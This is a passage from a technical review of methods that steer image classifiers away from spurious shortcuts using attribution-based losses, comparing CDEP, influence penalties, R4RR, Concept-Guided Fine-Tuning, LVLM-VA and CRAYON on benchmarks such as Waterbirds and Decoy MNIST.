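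CDEP's gain was smaller on real skin lesion images, where colored patches like those in ISIC19 appear in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. On test images without patches, CDEP raised F1 from 0.56 to 0.61, but leaving out the training images with patches gave 0.59. The gradient penalty lowered F1 to 0.46, although memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and prevented a wider search for good settings. The networks trained with and without CDEP also learned that rulers appear more often next to malignant lesions, a cue nobody had marked.

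### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one of its training examples changed. Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, used this to measure how strongly each input value affects what the model learns. For an example with loss L, the effect of changing the input x on the parameters θ is approximately

H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇_θ L,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Inverting H is expensive, so they replaced it with the identity matrix, summed the remaining derivatives for each input value, and multiplied the result by the input gradient. The penalty is the square of this product at the marked values.

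The two-feature model from earlier shows a possible weakness. There, the derivative of the loss with respect to weight wᵢ is −s · yxᵢ, with s = 1/(1 + e^(yz)). Differentiating again with respect to xⱼ gives

s(1 − s) wⱼxᵢ, minus sy if i = j.

Every term contains s, which approaches zero as the model becomes confident in the correct answer. The influence penalty therefore shrinks on examples that the model already fits well, including those it fits through the shortcut, unless its weight is very large. Shao and colleagues used weights from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁸, so a weight that works on one dataset may not work on another.

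They tested the method on photographs of horses and dogs, where some images contain a source tag, and on photographs of healthy and diseased leaves. They randomized either the marked pixels (the tag or the background) or all the other pixels. A classifier that ignores the marked pixels should do well when those pixels are randomized and have accuracy near 50% when all the others are.

| Accuracy, % | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Influence penalty |
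|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and dogs, marked pixels randomized | 71 | 81 | 84 |
| Horses and dogs, other pixels randomized | 74 | 65 | 76 |
| Leaves, marked pixels randomized | 50 | 54 | 62 |
| Leaves, other pixels randomized | 70 | 54 | 51 |

The influence penalty did better on the leaves. On the horses and dogs, it gave the highest accuracy without the tag, but the network also scored 76% when little except the tag area was intact, slightly more than with no penalty. The gradient penalty reduced that figure to 65%, so it seems to have weakened the shortcut more. Training a small network on Decoy MNIST took 9 minutes with the influence penalty and 7 with the gradient penalty. *Influence Tuning* (2021) applies a related idea to text and reports better results than adversarial training in a controlled test.

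### Comparisons since 2023

The best loss still depends on how localization is measured, which was the main pattern in 2023. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, applied three losses to the same class activation map in a ResNet-50 that identifies 200 bird species. Their cross-entropy loss also penalizes evidence outside the box, unlike the version Rao and colleagues tested. The Dice loss measures the overlap between the map and the box.

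| Loss on the map | Accuracy, % | Evidence in box, % | Box overlap score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 78.8 | 58.4 |
| Energy | 74.7 | 86.6 | 65.1 |
| Dice | 74.8 | 78.6 | 69.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 73.7 | 83.7 | 76.9 |

Energy again led on the share of evidence in the box, and a loss that rewards filling the box led on overlap. On two sets of chest X-rays, however, cross-entropy matched or slightly beat Energy on the share of evidence too, which is Energy's own measure. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Dembinsky and colleagues included B-cos networks, so their newer comparisons do not test that part of the 2023 ranking.

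Liang and colleagues also trained an internal gate, a map that multiplies the network's features, to match the box. They computed Grad-CAM but left it out of the loss. With the Swin-T transformer, training the gate raised the overlap score from 28.0% to 89.6%. When they blocked the gradient through the gate, which leaves every prediction unchanged, the score fell to 25.6%, so the apparent improvement came from the gate's shape appearing in the Grad-CAM map. In the ResNet-50, blocking that gradient made almost no difference.

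Some evidence suggests that attribution losses improve accuracy beyond what the masks alone provide. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) constrains attributions over subsets of the image and compares the result with controls that receive the same masks but no attribution loss. The masks alone did not fully account for the gains in accuracy. In contrast, Dembinsky and colleagues found that training on masked images worked better.

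A classifier can score well on localization and still rely on a shortcut. In another test, Liang and colleagues trained classifiers on images of cats and dogs in which the species correlated with the background. With a cross-entropy loss on the activation map, 61.5% of the evidence fell on the target region. But the classifier performed at chance on images that showed only the animal, and swapping the background changed about 74% of its predictions.

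## Matching activation maps in two training phases

Right for the Right Regions (R4RR) also applies its loss to a class activation map, but only after the network has trained for a while on the labels alone. As in GALS, the user describes the task in words, but the maps, loss and training schedule are different. In an undergraduate thesis, *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification*, Yang (2026) reports that R4RR reaches a worst-group accuracy of 84.8% on Waterbirds-100%, compared with 40.3% for ordinary training.

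### Maps from two word lists

R4RR gets its guidance maps from WeCLIP+, a segmentation method that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Frozen CLIP-DINO*. WeCLIP+ requires lists of foreground and background words. For Waterbirds, the foreground list contains only "bird", and the background list names common land and water scenery. WeCLIP, the predecessor that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) described in *Frozen CLIP*, already includes "lake", "water", "land" and "grass" in its default background list.

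CLIP scores the image against every word in both lists. If Y_c is the scaled similarity for word c, a softmax turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1:

s_c = e^(Y_c) / Σ e^(Y_c′), summed over all words c′.

WeCLIP+ then applies Grad-CAM to the share for "bird", whereas GALS applies it to the similarity itself. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter*, introduced this step because CLIP's maps confused objects with their usual surroundings, such as boats with water. With only the words "bird" and "water", the gradient with respect to an image feature f is

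∂s_bird/∂f = s_bird · s_water · (∂Y_bird/∂f − ∂Y_water/∂f).

Suppose a feature that responds to ripples has a gradient of 0.2 for "bird" and 0.5 for "water". In GALS, it would count as evidence for "bird" because 0.2 is positive. After the softmax, its weight is proportional to 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so ripples count against "bird". A feature that responds to feathers, with gradients of 0.6 and 0.1, keeps a positive weight. This makes the map less likely to cover the lake, but someone has to supply background words such as "water". For Decoy MNIST, these words included "corner" and "patch", which describe the spurious cue. Yang reports that general-purpose background words also work well, so a developer may not need to know the cue in advance.

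The words go into an odd template, as in "a clean origami of bird". Lin and colleagues chose it because it produced the most even scores across different objects in the same photograph. That reason doesn't apply to Waterbirds, where "bird" is the only foreground word, but Yang kept the template to avoid adding another variable.

The first map often covers only the most distinctive part of an object. WeCLIP+ therefore estimates how similar the image's patches are to each other and spreads high values to similar patches, for example from a bird's head to its wing. It uses features from CLIP and DINO, a vision model that learned without labels. Both models stay frozen while a few small added layers are trained. On the VOC 2012 test set, WeCLIP+ reached a mean overlap of 83.9% with the correct outlines, compared with 77.2% for WeCLIP. Yang did not measure how well its maps match the birds in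 Waterbirds.

### The alignment loss

R4RR shrinks each guidance map to the grid of the classifier's CAM, which is 7 by 7 cells for a ResNet-50, so most of the detail in the outline disappears. It then divides the values by their sum, which gives a distribution p over the cells. For the classifier, it takes the CAM of the correct class, sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest to lie between 0 and 1. If aⱼ is the result in cell j, a second softmax gives the distribution

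qⱼ = e^(aⱼ) / Σᵢ e^(aᵢ).

The alignment loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, and training minimizes

L = cross-entropy + λ Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ).

Substituting the formula for q gives

Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ) = log Σᵢ e^(aᵢ) − Σⱼ pⱼaⱼ + Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ.

The first term on the right penalizes evidence anywhere in the image, the second rewards evidence on the bird, and the third depends only on the guidance map. The rescaling prevents the classifier from lowering the loss just by shrinking its whole CAM. Unlike a gradient penalty, the loss needs no second derivatives when it uses an ordinary CAM.

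As an example, suppose the bird fills 4 of the 49 cells, a lake fills 20, and the other 25 contribute nothing.

| Rescaled CAM on the bird | Rescaled CAM on the lake | Share of evidence from the lake | Alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 1.637 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 33% | 1.674 |
| 1 | 1 | 83% | 2.116 |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 3.037 |

The loss cannot reach zero here, because every aⱼ lies between 0 and 1 and the largest qⱼ is therefore at most e ≈ 2.7 times the smallest. The loss also adds only a small penalty for weak evidence spread over many cells. In the second row, the lake supplies a third of the evidence but adds only 0.037 to the loss. The large λ compensates for this. On Waterbirds-100% it was 496, which turns 0.037 into about 18. For comparison, a pure guess between two classes has a cross-entropy of 0.69.

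### Results

Training has two phases. In the first, the network minimizes only the cross-entropy. The second phase resets the optimizer, changes the learning rate and adds the alignment loss. Yang tuned the epoch at which the second phase starts, arriving at epoch 73 of 200 for Waterbirds-100% and epoch 109 for Waterbirds-95%. Only networks from the second phase were candidates for the final model.

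The table compares R4RR with three other methods over five runs. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) uses no masks. It retrains the last layer of an ordinary network, giving more weight to the examples that the network predicts poorly.

| Accuracy, % | Average, 95% | Worst group, 95% | Average, 100% | Worst group, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.1 | 71.2 | 70.2 | 40.3 |
| GALS, retuned | 89.1 | 76.0 | 79.9 | 57.2 |
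| AFR | 91.9 | 90.4 | 69.6 | 38.4 |
| R4RR | 90.2 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 84.8 |

AFR did best on Waterbirds-95%. On Waterbirds-100% it did no better than ordinary training, because that dataset has no counterexamples for AFR or group DRO to upweight. Guidance about regions is therefore most useful when the data contain no counterexamples. If a developer has some counterexamples, reweighting is simpler and may work better.

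The gain on Waterbirds-100% is far larger than the usual differences between baselines. In *Attention IoU* (2025), the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training fell from 81% to 21% as the share of birds on their usual background rose from 50% to 100%. R4RR's 84.8% is slightly above the 81% from data where bird and background were uncorrelated, although the setups differ.

The comparison with GALS is less certain. Yang tuned four versions of GALS, with 50 trials each, and reported the best one for each dataset. On Waterbirds-100%, the best version used maps from CLIP's vision transformer. The original version, which uses maps from CLIP's ResNet-50, reached 38.1% in the worst group after retuning, although Petryk and colleagues had reported 56.7%. The search range included the penalty strength that Petryk and colleagues used, so 50 trials may not be enough to find good settings. Even so, R4RR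 is 28 points ahead of either team's best GALS result.

On the red meat photographs, R4RR averaged 73.2%, compared with 71.9% for GALS and 67.3% for ordinary training. A linear classifier on CLIP's features averaged more, at 76.6%, but its accuracy on the worst class was 54.0%, compared with 60.9% for R4RR. On Decoy MNIST, R4RR reached 96.6%, GALS 73.2% and ordinary training 45.9%. Yang reused the Waterbirds-100% settings for Decoy MNIST. This may have put GALS at a disadvantage, because the right weight for a raw gradient penalty depends on the scale of the network's gradients. R4RR rescales its maps, so its weight should transfer more easily.

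R4RR also had the highest Pointing Game scores, 76.6% on Waterbirds-95% and 74.7% on Waterbirds-100%, compared with 69.4% and 59.3% for GALS. These scores add little evidence, because Yang describes them as based on the peak of the CAM, which R4RR trains directly.

### Better maps or better optimization?

To find out why R4RR beats GALS, Yang paired each method's maps with the other's loss and schedule, and tuned each combination separately. The table shows worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and worst-class accuracy for red meat.

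| Loss and schedule | Source of maps | Waterbirds-95% | Waterbirds-100% | Red meat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GALS | CLIP ResNet-50 | 69.2 | 38.1 | 57.0 |
| GALS | CLIP transformer | 76.0 | 57.2 | 54.6 |
| GALS | WeCLIP+ | 70.4 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| R4RR | CLIP ResNet-50 | 83.8 | 76.2 | 52.3 |
| R4RR | CLIP transformer | 71.6 | 72.6 | 51.0 |
| R4RR | WeCLIP+ | 87.1 | 84.8 | 60.9 |

(For the last row, the thesis's own version of this comparison gives 85.6% on Waterbirds-100%, the same figure it reports elsewhere for a variant with a different CLIP model. The main result is 84.8%.)

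On Waterbirds-100%, most of the gain comes from the loss and schedule. With the ResNet-50 maps, switching from GALS's training to R4RR's raised worst-group accuracy from 38.1% to 76.2%. Keeping GALS's training but switching to the WeCLIP+ maps raised it only to 40.9%, an increase within the variation between runs. That accuracy is also well below the result with the transformer maps.

A better map may not help GALS much because the map only determines where the penalty applies. A network can reduce the penalty by shrinking its gradients, without relying more on the bird, whereas R4RR's loss rewards evidence on the bird.

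Map quality still matters with R4RR's training. Replacing either kind of CLIP map with WeCLIP+ maps added 9 to 12 points on Waterbirds-100% and 9 to 10 points on red meat. On red meat, R4RR's training with the older maps did worse than GALS with the same maps, so the new loss is not an improvement by itself. It may follow the map more closely, which would make its results depend more on map quality.

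The choice of vision-language model had a similar effect. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP 2 inside WeCLIP+ lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100% only from 84.8% to 81.6%, but average accuracy on red meat fell from 73.2% to 67.9%, which is about the level of ordinary training. Birds are probably easier to locate than meat on a crowded plate.

### When to start the alignment

The comparison above changes the loss and the schedule together. Yang also kept R4RR's loss and maps and changed only the order of training:

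| Worst-group accuracy, % | Waterbirds-95% | Waterbirds-100% |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment first | 67.6 | 44.6 |
| Both losses from the start | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Classification first, then both | 87.1 | 84.8 |

On Waterbirds-95%, the first two schedules did worse than ordinary training, which reached 71.2%. On Waterbirds-100%, the loss and the schedule seem to contribute about equally. With WeCLIP+ maps, replacing the gradient penalty with the KL loss raised worst-group accuracy from 40.9% to 63.4%, and delaying that loss raised it to 84.8%. Yang did not report results for a delayed gradient penalty, which might also improve on GALS.

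Yang suggests that a network trained with both losses from the start may settle on an easy shortcut before the alignment can take effect. The successful schedule doesn't fit this explanation well, because on Waterbirds-100% it gives the network 73 epochs of unconstrained training on images whose background always matches the label, which is plenty of time to learn the shortcut. R4RR therefore probably removes a shortcut that the network has already learned.

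A more plausible explanation is that the CAM is uninformative at first because the new last layer starts with random weights. With λ near 500, an early alignment loss would dominate training before the map reflects any evidence about the classes. Alignment alone also can't teach the model to tell landbirds from waterbirds, because the phrase is "bird" for both. A third possibility is the learning rate, which dropped to about an eighth of its earlier value when the alignment began. The ablation doesn't separate these explanations.

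The best starting point also depends on the dataset. For red meat, the selected values were epoch 2 of 150 and a λ of only 11, which is almost the same as using both losses from the start. Small changes to the starting point matter little, since moving it by 10 epochs on Waterbirds-100% gave worst-group accuracies of 83.1% and 83.9%.

*Learning to Look* (Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi, 2025), an earlier version of the method, used the opposite order. It trained on alignment alone for the first 11 or 13 of 30 epochs and then added classification. It also computed the KL divergence in the other direction, from the classifier's map to the guidance map. It reached 96.2% on Decoy MNIST, so alignment first can work on a simple task with a small network.

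It also reached 64.9% on ColorMNIST, where the baseline scored 0.1% and CDEP 31.0%. This is surprising, because the spurious color and the digit's shape occupy the same pixels. For this dataset, the researchers reduced each mask to a thin band along the digit's outline. The band still contains color, but it may favor features that respond to edges. The phrase "digit" did not specify this narrower mask, so the result depends partly on an instruction the researchers added by hand.

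### Damaged maps

Yang tested how well R4RR tolerates bad maps by either heavily blurring a fixed 15% of the training maps or inverting them so that they marked the background instead of the bird.

| Worst-group or worst-class accuracy, % | Original maps | 15% blurred | 15% inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-95% | 87.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 |
| Waterbirds-100% | 84.8 | 85.0 | 84.0 |
| Decoy MNIST | 95.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 |
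| Red meat | 60.9 | 58.7 | 59.4 |

All the changes are within the variation between runs. Inverting 15% of the maps has little effect because, on average, the maps still strongly favor the object. Suppose a bird fills 4 of 49 cells. A correct map gives each of those cells a weight of 1/4, and an inverted map gives each of the other 45 cells a weight of 1/45. Averaged over a training set with 15% inverted maps, a bird cell gets 0.85/4 ≈ 0.21 and a background cell gets 0.15/45 ≈ 0.003. Blurring a map is an even milder error, since its highest values usually stay near the object.

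With entirely random maps, no such majority would exist. The result at 15% therefore can't be extrapolated to 100%, and it doesn't show how much of R4RR's gain would remain without any information about the bird. Some of the gain might remain, because the second phase also restarts the optimizer and changes the learning rate. Measuring how much requires a control with random guidance for every image.

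The test also applies the damage to a fixed subset of images, regardless of what they show. Real errors may be systematic. For example, a map might include water whenever a duck is on a lake. Yang acknowledges that the classifier may inherit such errors.

### Tuning with balanced validation data

R4RR needs no background labels for its training images, but Yang chose its settings using validation images that contradict the shortcut. In the Waterbirds-100% training set, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water. The validation set has 465 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water, and 134 waterbirds on each background, so 600 images, half the set, break this pattern. Yang used the average accuracy over the four groups to choose λ, the starting epoch and both learning rates from 50 trials, and to decide which stage of training to keep.

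The search depends on the balance of the validation images much more than on their background labels. Each class is split evenly between the backgrounds, so averaging over the two classes gives almost the same number as averaging over the four groups. If the validation set were as biased as the training set, a network that recognizes only water would score about as well as one that recognizes birds.

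The other trained methods in the comparison used the same validation images as R4RR. The comparison is still incomplete for a developer who has such a validation set, because they could move some of its 600 exceptions into training and might then not need the maps. AFR reached 90.4% with only the 240 exceptions in the Waterbirds-95% training set, though it also used balanced validation data.

The 84.8% figure is optimistic for someone who has only biased data. Rao and colleagues removed the exceptions from their validation set and reached at most 56.1% in the worst group, although their method also differed in other ways. Nobody has reported R4RR's result on Waterbirds-100% with such a validation set.

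Decoy MNIST comes closer to this situation. Its validation images contain the same decoys as its training images, so Yang did not tune on it and instead adapted the settings from Waterbirds-100% to the smaller network and shorter training. Yang used the biased validation images only to choose the stage of training, and R4RR still reached 96.6%. Reusing settings from a benchmark can therefore work, at least when the cue is as easy to locate as a gray square. R4RR also tolerates moderate errors in those settings. On Waterbirds-100%, worst-group accuracy stayed between 82.5% and 85.1% when λ changed by a quarter in either direction.

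Another option is to use the maps for tuning. In the earlier version, Yang and colleagues ranked settings by

validation accuracy × (1 − alignment loss),

so a network with high accuracy and a poorly aligned CAM would rank low even if the validation images were biased. The formula breaks down when the alignment loss exceeds 1, because the score is then negative and higher accuracy makes it worse. A more basic problem is that it selects networks by the explanation they were trained to produce, which was a poor guide to behavior in the cat and dog test by Liang and colleagues. A few dozen photographs of birds in unusual places would be a more direct check.

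## More detailed instructions: object parts and critiques of explanations

GALS and R4RR apply one instruction to every training image, such as "a photo of a bird". Someone who knows the task could often give more detail, for example which parts of a bird identify its species or which marks on an X-ray have nothing to do with the patient. Two methods from 2026 use a separate instruction for each class. In Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning (CFT), a language model lists the visible features of each class. In LVLM-Aided Visual Alignment (LVLM-VA), a large vision-language model checks a classifier's explanations against a person's description.

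### From a list of concepts to a mask

In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (CFT), Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) argue that the outline of a whole object is too coarse a guide, because a robust classifier should use distinctive parts such as a bird's wings or long beak. CFT starts with a vision transformer that can already classify ImageNet photographs. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, lists concepts for each class, and the segmenter Grounded SAM outlines each concept it finds in the training images. The outlines combine into a region mask S, which is 1 wherever at least one concept appears and 0 elsewhere. The class names are the only words that come from a person.

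The lists follow a procedure that Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. They asked a language model for the most important features for recognizing a class, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. They then deleted long phrases, near-duplicates and concepts too similar to a class name.

CFT adds a filter based on 30 images per class. It keeps a concept if Grounded SAM detects it in at least 15% of those images. The outlined concepts must also overlap with the object's outline by at least 20%, but this second test removed no concepts that had passed the first. The filter left 1,852 concepts for 500 classes, or fewer than four per class on average.

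The filter helps, but it isn't clear by how much. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, accuracy was 27.9% with the standard thresholds and 26.0% with no filter. Looser thresholds of 5% and 10% gave an accuracy of 25.1%, although one would expect it to fall between the other two accuracies. Elisha and colleagues also compared the thresholds on the same test sets they used to evaluate the method, which makes the best setting look slightly better than it is.

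### Relevance propagation as a training target

CFT compares the mask with a relevance map from AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for transformers. LRP starts with the class score and passes it backward through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed into it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the governing principle of conservation, under which the relevances in every layer add up to the class score.

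If Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that links image patch i in one layer of a vision transformer to patch j in the next, Elisha and colleagues give the backward step as

Φᵢ (earlier layer) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Φⱼ (later layer) / (Σₖ Aₖⱼ + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose patch j has a relevance of 3 and its attention weights are 0.5 for a patch showing the beak, 0.3 for one showing a wing and 0.2 for one showing water. These patches then receive 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6, which again add up to 3.

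The formula covers only the attention step. Transformers also contain MLP blocks, which process each patch separately. Some early versions of LRP for transformers left these blocks out, but AttnLRP includes them. In practice, AttnLRP needs only one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes the calculation as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, with special rules for attention and normalization layers. AttnLRP is therefore related to Input × Gradient.

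Elisha and colleagues chose LRP partly because they take conservation to guarantee a faithful map. Conservation is a weak guarantee, since dividing the score equally among all patches would also conserve it. CFT's loss also needs relevance values between 0 and 1, and after rescaling to that range, the values no longer add up to the score. A better reason to use AttnLRP is that it worked best in their tests. Replacing it with Grad-CAM lowered accuracy from 27.8% to 25.9% on ImageNet-A and from 48.5% to 43.3% on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic depictions.

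The alignment loss has two terms:

L_concept = −(1/|S|) Σ log Φₚ, summed over patches p inside the mask,

L_non-concept = −(1/|S̄|) Σ log(1 − Φₚ), summed over patches p outside it.

Here |S| and |S̄| are the numbers of patches inside and outside the mask. The first term rewards high relevance on every part of every concept, and the second penalizes relevance anywhere else. The second term has the larger weight, 1.2 compared with 0.5, because Elisha and colleagues consider reliance on the surroundings the main problem.

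Averaging over the region makes the penalty weak for small cues. In a grid of 14 by 14 patches with 30 in the mask, a lake that covers 80 of the other 166 patches, each with a relevance of 0.9, adds 1.11 to L_non-concept. A logo that covers one patch with the same relevance adds only 0.014, even if the classifier depends on it just as much.

A third term keeps the predictions stable. It is the cross-entropy between the model's output and the class that the model currently predicts, so it rewards confidence in that class whether or not it is correct. Elisha and colleagues write that without such a term the maps come to resemble the masks but accuracy drops severely. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, made the same observation about an earlier method that CFT builds on. The measured drop in CFT is milder than these descriptions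 suggest:

| ViT-B accuracy, % | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.5 | 16.1 | 35.1 |
| CFT, all terms | 82.6 | 24.1 | 42.3 |
| Without the stability term | 79.8 | 18.0 | 39.7 |
| True labels in the stability term | 82.6 | 21.4 | 41.6 |
| Without L_concept | 81.3 | 24.1 | 42.1 |
| Without L_non-concept | 82.5 | 19.1 | 41.7 |

Removing the stability term lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on ordinary ImageNet images but by 6.1 points on ImageNet-A, which was three quarters of the gain on that dataset. The term therefore does more than preserve existing accuracy. Using the true labels in its place preserved accuracy on ordinary images equally well but gave a smaller gain on ImageNet-A.

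Rewarding relevance on the concepts made no difference on ImageNet-A. The gain there came mainly from suppressing relevance outside the concepts, although this still depends on the concepts to determine which regions to suppress. On ObjectNet, removing either alignment term changed accuracy by less than a point, so each term seems able to largely substitute for the other.

### Results on shifted images

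CFT needs little data. Elisha and colleagues fine-tuned for 50 epochs on 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes, which is half of ImageNet's classes. They tested three vision transformers and one convolutional network on five sets of images that differ from ImageNet's training photographs. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that standard models misclassify. ObjectNet varies the background, viewpoint and pose of objects. ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons and sculptures, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. SI-Score contains synthetic images that vary an object's location, size and rotation.

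The most informative comparison uses the same loss with two kinds of mask. The table shows results for ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, averaged over the three parts of SI-Score.

| Accuracy, % | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | SI-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.5 | 16.1 | 35.1 | 33.8 | 35.5 | 42.7 |
| Whole-object masks | 80.3 | 24.1 | 41.7 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
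| Concept masks | 82.6 | 26.1 | 42.3 | 36.7 | 36.3 | 49.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from guiding the model toward the object, which both kinds of mask do. On ImageNet-A, whole-object masks account for 8 of the 10 points. The extra detail in concept masks adds 2 points there and less than 1 on the other shifted sets. The 2 points are uncertain, because the table of loss terms lists CFT at 24.1% on ImageNet-A, the same as whole-object masks. The clearest advantage of concept masks is on ordinary ImageNet images, where whole-object masks reduced accuracy.

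The masks may also be more similar than their names suggest, because the question about superclasses produces words such as "fish", for which Grounded SAM would outline the whole animal.

Chefer and colleagues had already reached 24.1% on ImageNet-A and 42.2% on ObjectNet with the same model, using whole-object masks and a squared-error loss. Their gains were about as large when an unsupervised method located the objects, so the gains didn't depend on hand-drawn outlines or a list of parts.

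The main comparison in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* shows much larger gains, with ViT-B improving from 13.3% to 27.8% on ImageNet-A, from 33.3% to 54.3% on ObjectNet and from 30.3% to 48.5% on ImageNet-R. These figures don't fit the rest of the paper. In a breakdown by class, CFT reaches 35.5% on ImageNet-R for the classes used in fine-tuning and 37.0% for the others. The overall accuracy must lie between those two numbers, so 48.5% can't describe the same model. The smaller gains are more credible because their starting accuracies match those of Chefer and colleagues.

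The breakdown by class also shows how far the benefit extends beyond classes with masks. The table gives the average change across the four models, in percentage points.

| Test set | Classes with masks | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | +7.3 | +8.0 |
| ObjectNet | +6.1 | +6.5 |
| ImageNet-R | +4.5 | +2.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +2.4 | +0.8 |

The models had learned the held-out classes in their original training, but fine-tuning included no masks or concepts for them. On photographs, these classes improved as much as the others, so CFT does more than teach the model a list of parts for each class. If the models learned to rely less on the surroundings in general, that would explain the result, but it would also mean that the particular concepts matter less than you would expect from the method's name. Guidance about particular classes seems to matter more for art and sketches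 than for photographs.

### Translating explanations into words and back

*LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) starts from the classifier's explanations, whereas CFT makes its masks without using what the classifier has learned. The method, LVLM-VA, is for small classifiers in fields such as medicine, where an expert can describe a disease but has no time to mark hundreds of images. A vision-language model describes the classifier's explanations in words and applies the expert's description to individual images.

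The first translation begins with an attribution map from DeepLIFT-SHAP, which gives every pixel a share of the difference between the class score for this image and the average score. Let Φᵢ⁺ be the attribution of pixel i with negative values set to zero. Dividing by the total gives

pᵢ = Φᵢ⁺ / Σⱼ Φⱼ⁺,

the share of the positive evidence at that pixel. LVLM-VA then fits a mixture of J bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to the pixels' positions, with each pixel weighted by pᵢ, and assigns every pixel to its most probable component. The weight of a component equals the share of positive evidence it explains. If a small hospital tag supplies 30% of the evidence in an X-ray, it can get a region of its own with a weight of about 0.3.

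A vision-language model called the Critic receives the image, the map of regions, an overlay of the two, the correct label and the expert's description of the class. It reasons in writing about what each region contains and whether it is relevant. A language model called the Judge turns this text into a yes-or-no verdict for each region. A person can influence the Judge by providing example verdicts.

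The verdicts then become a mask A, which is 1 in every region judged spurious and 0 elsewhere. Fine-tuning uses the original loss from Ross and colleagues, which penalizes squared input gradients wherever A is 1. It mixes the annotated images with ordinary training images so that the classifier retains what it learned earlier.

To call the Critic less often, Koebler and colleagues annotate only the images on which the classifier is most confident. They reason that shortcuts are easy to learn and so produce confident predictions. In their X-ray dataset, 56% of the images chosen this way contained the spurious cue, compared with 25% of randomly chosen images and 2% of those on which the classifier was least confident.

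On Decoy MNIST, the method came close to the accuracy achieved with exact masks of the gray squares. The two medical datasets are harder tests:

- **Knee X-rays.** The task is to distinguish healthy knees from knees with moderate osteoarthritis. The researchers added "L" or "R" tags to 50% of the healthy training images and 2.5% of the arthritic ones.
- **Skin lesions.** The task is to distinguish benign from malignant lesions. Colored bandages appear in half of the 1,800 benign training images and in only ten of the 1,800 malignant ones.

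In both test sets, the cue is equally common in the two classes. LVLM-VA raised worst-group accuracy on the X-rays by 16 points, with a standard deviation of 6 over seven runs, and also raised it significantly on the skin lesions. It was the only method tested that did so without lowering overall accuracy. Discarding training images until all groups were the same size gave a larger worst-group gain on the X-rays but lowered overall accuracy a lot, as expected from a method that keeps only 40 of 3,600 images on the skin data. LVLM-VA needs no labels marking which images contain a tag or bandage.

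The Critic could not identify which part of a knee mattered, so it marked only the regions with the tag. On the skin images it could easily find the lesion, so it marked everything else, including shadows and reflections that no one had mentioned. Whether the procedure specifies what to ignore or what to use therefore depends on what the vision-language model can recognize.

Koebler and colleagues also varied the model and how they divided the image. Verdict accuracy in the table is the percentage of flagged regions that contained part of the tag.

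| Knee X-rays | Verdict accuracy, % | Worst-group gain, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 20 |
| GPT-4o, regions from SAM | 87 | 11 |

Gains were larger when the Critic's judgments were more accurate, although the standard deviation for GPT-5 was 9 points. GPT-5 never flagged a region that contained no part of the tag, so recognizing a tag is no longer the problem, at least for a cue this simple. However, this measure doesn't count tags that the Critic missed. With GPT-4o-mini, more than half of the flagged regions contained no part of the tag, yet the classifier still improved. Many of those regions may have been empty margins, where a penalty does little harm.

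SAM segments worked less well because they often combined the tag with part of the knee, so the Critic had to keep or reject both. Regions based on the explanation separate the two more often, provided the explanation highlights the tag. If a classifier uses a tag but the attribution map barely highlights it, the tag may end up in a larger region that the Critic marks as relevant.

Koebler and colleagues also asked 18 people with data science backgrounds to check the results. The participants agreed with the choice of irrelevant regions in 88% of cases and preferred the explanations after fine-tuning in 86%. That preference is weaker evidence than the gain in worst-group accuracy, because the penalty targets the regions that people want the explanations to highlight less.

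### Yes-or-no answers about saliency maps

A person can also critique an explanation without describing anything. *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (Lee, Payani and Chau, 2024) introduced CRAYON, a method in which people answer one yes-or-no question about each training image. For Waterbirds-95%, they saw the classifier's Grad-CAM map and judged whether the strong highlight was mainly on the bird. Two people judged each map, and CRAYON used only the maps on which they agreed. Across three datasets, 5,893 people took part.

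CRAYON uses the original map itself as guidance. Let M be the map that people judged and M′ the map of the classifier during fine-tuning, both scaled to a maximum of 1. The penalty is

Σ M′(1 − M) if the answer was yes, and Σ M′M if it was no.

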